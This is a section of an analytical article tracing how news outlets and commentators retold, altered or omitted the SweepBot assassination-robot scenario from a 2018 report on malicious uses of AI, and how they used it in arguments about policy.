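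## How the scenario has been retold and cited

Hundreds of news providers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, covered the report by Brundage and colleagues, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The SweepBot scenario got far less attention. One news agency, a few magazines and websites, a newspaper columnist and a campaigning institute retold it, mostly in the first days after publication. Other writers cited the report but did not mention the robot.

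### The news agency's version

Agence France-Presse (AFP) did the most to spread the scenario, because other outlets reprinted its story. SecurityWeek's *Top Experts Warn Against ‘Malicious Use’ of AI* and the Saudi Gazette describe the plot in identical words. In their mostly accurate summary, a SweepBot with a bomb inside slips into the German finance ministry among machines of the same make, cleans for a while, then closes in on the minister.

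AFP calls the SweepBot story a "plausible scenario" and, two sentences later, a "sci-fi storyline". Both descriptions are fair. Brundage and colleagues introduce the "Scenarios" chapter as "a range of plausible uses" of AI for malicious ends, and the passage is plainly fiction. The layout may have confused hurried readers, though, because the heading "Hypothetical scenario" appears above the two digital security stories but not above the SweepBot story.

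AFP made two small changes. It gave the robot "hidden facial recognition software", where the original has only "visual detection", and it reworded the sentence about the explosion but presented it as a direct quotation.

A bigger problem is that some coverage gives a longer period than the report's own limit of five years. AFP describes the plot and then quotes co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the report imagined the world "in the next five to 10 years". He was talking about the whole report, but the placement makes his remark read as a date for the robot. Gizmodo Australia also gave five to ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh's university looked a decade ahead in its launch statement too, so journalists did not invent the longer period. The choice of period affects any verdict on the scenario, because the five-year limit ran out before offices had the robots that the plot needs, while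 a ten-year limit runs until February 2028.

AFP's Spanish story differs from its English one. In En Segundos' *La inteligencia artificial podría caer en malas manos, advierten expertos* (2018), the robot finds the minister by sight, as in the original, and the story calls the scenarios hypothetical. But it doesn't name the ministry or country, and the minister is now masculine, though that may only be Spanish grammar. The robots are *traficados*, which normally means "trafficked". The story has a Paris dateline, so the translator was probably working from the French *trafiqués* ("tampered with").

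### How the robot came to be hacked

HuffPost UK's *Experts Warn AI Is Now A 'Clear And Present Danger'* differs most from the report. In its version, a terrorist cell hacks a cleaning robot, which enters the ministry and replaces another robot that has gone. In the original, someone buys the robot with cash, all the ministry's own robots stay where they are, and the investigators don't know whether a group, a government or one person was responsible. HuffPost UK also counts three scenarios where the report has four, and announces three "interventions" but lists four, so some of these discrepancies may be due to haste.

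HuffPost UK could have taken the idea of hacking from several places. The CleanSecure story, a few pages before the SweepBot story, ends with a stolen password that would let a buyer take over a building's security robot. A later chapter of the report warns of "a service robot hacked from afar to carry out an attack indoors". HuffPost UK's wording is closest to OpenAI's launch post, which described malicious actors hacking a cleaning robot. The journalist might well have read that short post before the 100-page report, but the article doesn't give its source.

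Other journalists treated the two attacks separately. *The terrifying future of malicious artificial intelligence* (2018), on the military technology news site C4ISRNET, leaves out the SweepBot and correctly reports the warning about remotely hacked service robots. In *AI misuse report*, an article for the trade magazine Professional Security, Rowe asks whether someone could hack a service robot from afar and whether a terrorist might repurpose a cleaning robot for an assassination. The second question is the shortest retelling of the scenario, and it has no mistakes.

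The confusion affects which remedy looks sensible. According to AFP, the authors wanted policymakers and companies to make robot-operating software "unhackable". That, if it were possible, would stop the terrorists in HuffPost UK's version, but it would do less against a buyer who has the robot at home and can replace the software or the computer that runs it. The report's own fiction also gives reason to doubt such promises, because a stolen password gets round the CleanSecure manufacturer's guarantee.

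### Two sceptical readers

Reason's *Countering the Threat of the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from an American libertarian magazine, asks below its headline whether "smart Roombas booby-trapped with bombs" are in our future. A Roomba is a small household vacuum cleaner, so the joke shrinks the robot, but the article's one-sentence summary of the plot is accurate. (It is less accurate about Brundage, whom it places at the "Future of Life Institute at Oxford University", a mixture of two organisations.)

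The article also suggests that the idea behind the scenario, that AI is dual-use, could be a "fairly trite observation", because almost every technology can do harm as well as good, including sharp sticks, fire and aeroplanes. This objection is stronger against the SweepBot than against the report as a whole. Brundage and colleagues go on to discuss properties of AI that a sharp stick lacks, such as being easy to copy and able to outperform people, and Reason acknowledges them. The SweepBot scarcely illustrates either property and mainly shows that a useful machine, like a car, can carry a bomb.

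The most detailed criticism is Malik's (2018) *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, on 25 February 2018. It opens with the robot in the ministry. Malik may have taken the plot from AFP or from a source they shared, since both write that the robot "infiltrates" the ministry by "blending in" and both mention facial recognition, none of which is in the original passage.

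Malik prefers the report to warnings that AI will end the human race, because it deals with technology that exists or soon will. But he argues that in the SweepBot scenario "the problem exposed is not technology but security." He says the plot works only if the authorities fail to check a government building for explosives. He also points out that if a robot can blow itself up in front of a minister, a person can too.

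Malik is right about the ministry. Guards who checked every robot for explosives would have stopped the SweepBot, and the same check would stop a bomber on foot. His comparison with a human bomber is much weaker, because it ignores that the SweepBot's buyer can stay at a safe distance. His summary ends with the explosion and doesn't mention that the buyer got away.

Malik also argues that governments had panicked about high-tech terrorism, such as "dirty bombs", while real terrorists were driving cars into crowds. That was a fair point about attacks on the public, but it has held up less well for assassinations, since attackers used explosive drones against Venezuela's president less than six months after the column appeared. Malik thought it plausible that terrorists would use robots or drones, but he was at least as worried about the remedies, including more state surveillance and limits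 on who may see AI research.

### The missing ending and the case for registration

Malik stops at the explosion, and none of the press retellings mentions the scenario's last paragraph, which describes the failed search for the buyer. They therefore all leave out its point about anonymity. Without that point, the scenario is a story about a robot that kills someone, and readers can easily reply, as Malik did, that people can already do that.

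Cussins (2018) is the only writer who kept the point about anonymity, and she also made the clearest policy use of the scenario. She wrote *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* for the Future of Life Institute a week after the report came out. The institute was not neutral, since it had paid for part of the report and for the film *Slaughterbots*. Cussins describes the cleaning robot as a "non-traceable explosion device", which is nearly right, although the police do trace the robot but not its buyer. She writes that the idea may be frightening, but it shows why "robot registration requirements may be a useful option".

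Cussins's argument depends on the ending that the newspapers cut, since a register of robot owners might have given the investigators a name to follow up. Many countries already required owners to register some drones, and Cussins extends that rule to cleaning robots, but she does not explain which robots owners would have to register or who would keep the records.

Cussins uses the scenario much as its authors intended. She recommends such stories to help researchers and policymakers "explore possible futures" and think of responses, and she does not offer the SweepBot as evidence that attacks of this kind are likely. Her "may be a useful option" is about as strong a conclusion as one invented case can support, and a government would need to know much more before requiring every office to register its cleaning robots.

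| Retelling | How the robot gets in | How it finds the minister | Is the sender's anonymity part of the plot? | How the writer treats the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Follows the ministry's robots into a lift | "Visual detection" | Yes | Illustration |
| SecurityWeek (AFP, English) | Blends in with the others | Facial recognition | No | Plausible fiction, next to a five-to-ten-year horizon |
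| En Segundos (AFP, Spanish) | Slips in among the others | By sight | No | Hypothetical example |
| HuffPost UK | Replaces another robot after terrorists hack it | By sight | No | Example of a serious danger |
| Reason | Not stated | Not stated | No | Illustration |
| Malik | Blends in with the others | Facial recognition | No | Illustration that he finds unconvincing |
| Cussins | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Prompt for policy ideas |

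None of these writers treats the scenario as evidence. AFP comes closest to presenting it as a forecast, mainly because of where it put Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark.

### Works that cite the report without the robot

DW, Germany's international broadcaster, left the SweepBot scenario out of *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018), although its target is a German minister. The article, which credits both Reuters and AFP, mentions driverless car crashes and commercial drones. AFP's English story included the SweepBot, so DW's editors either cut it or were working from a different version.

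The World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could threaten our world* (2018) says it will present the report's scenarios, but its example of a physical attack is hacked self-driving cars, which it describes as part of the "biggest concern". Two of the report's authors described different worries to AFP, and neither singled out cleaning robots. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the political risk was the biggest, though less likely, and Brundage was particularly worried about terrorists using autonomous drones and about automated cyberattacks.

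A year and a half later, Ware (2019) presented part of the "Scenarios" chapter as a set of predictions in *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks. He was responding to a call for ideas from the chairs of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government. He writes that the report "predicts" five developments, including vehicles that deliver explosives and swarms of weapons. These are the five physical threats on the report's list, in the same order. Ware leaves out the SweepBot scenario, which appears between the first and second threats in the report.

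Brundage and colleagues wrote the list in the present tense, as though the attacks were already happening, so a reader who missed their caveat about forecasts could easily mistake it for a prediction.

Ware describes an untraceable assassination of a politician, but he takes it from Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In Tegmark's version, the terrorist gives a drone the victim's photograph and address, and the drone flies there, kills the person and destroys itself. This makes the same point about anonymity as the SweepBot scenario, but in a single sentence. Ware also discusses *Slaughterbots*, which had more than three million views by then. Perhaps so few writers borrowed the SweepBot because *Slaughterbots* had already given them a famous example of a small killer robot.

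Scholarly and official retellings are hard to find. Web searches for the plot in English, German, French and Spanish, and for the names of the robot and the minister, found retellings only in the press, from the Future of Life Institute, and in OpenAI's launch post, which describes the scenario briefly. Single queries in arXiv, PubMed and Wikipedia found no others. The searches did not separately cover parliamentary papers or the specialist literature on terrorism and drones, and they could have missed a paragraph inside a long document. One obvious place to look is *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a joint report by the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI) and counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT), because its subtitle includes the phrase "the malicious use of artificial intelligence".
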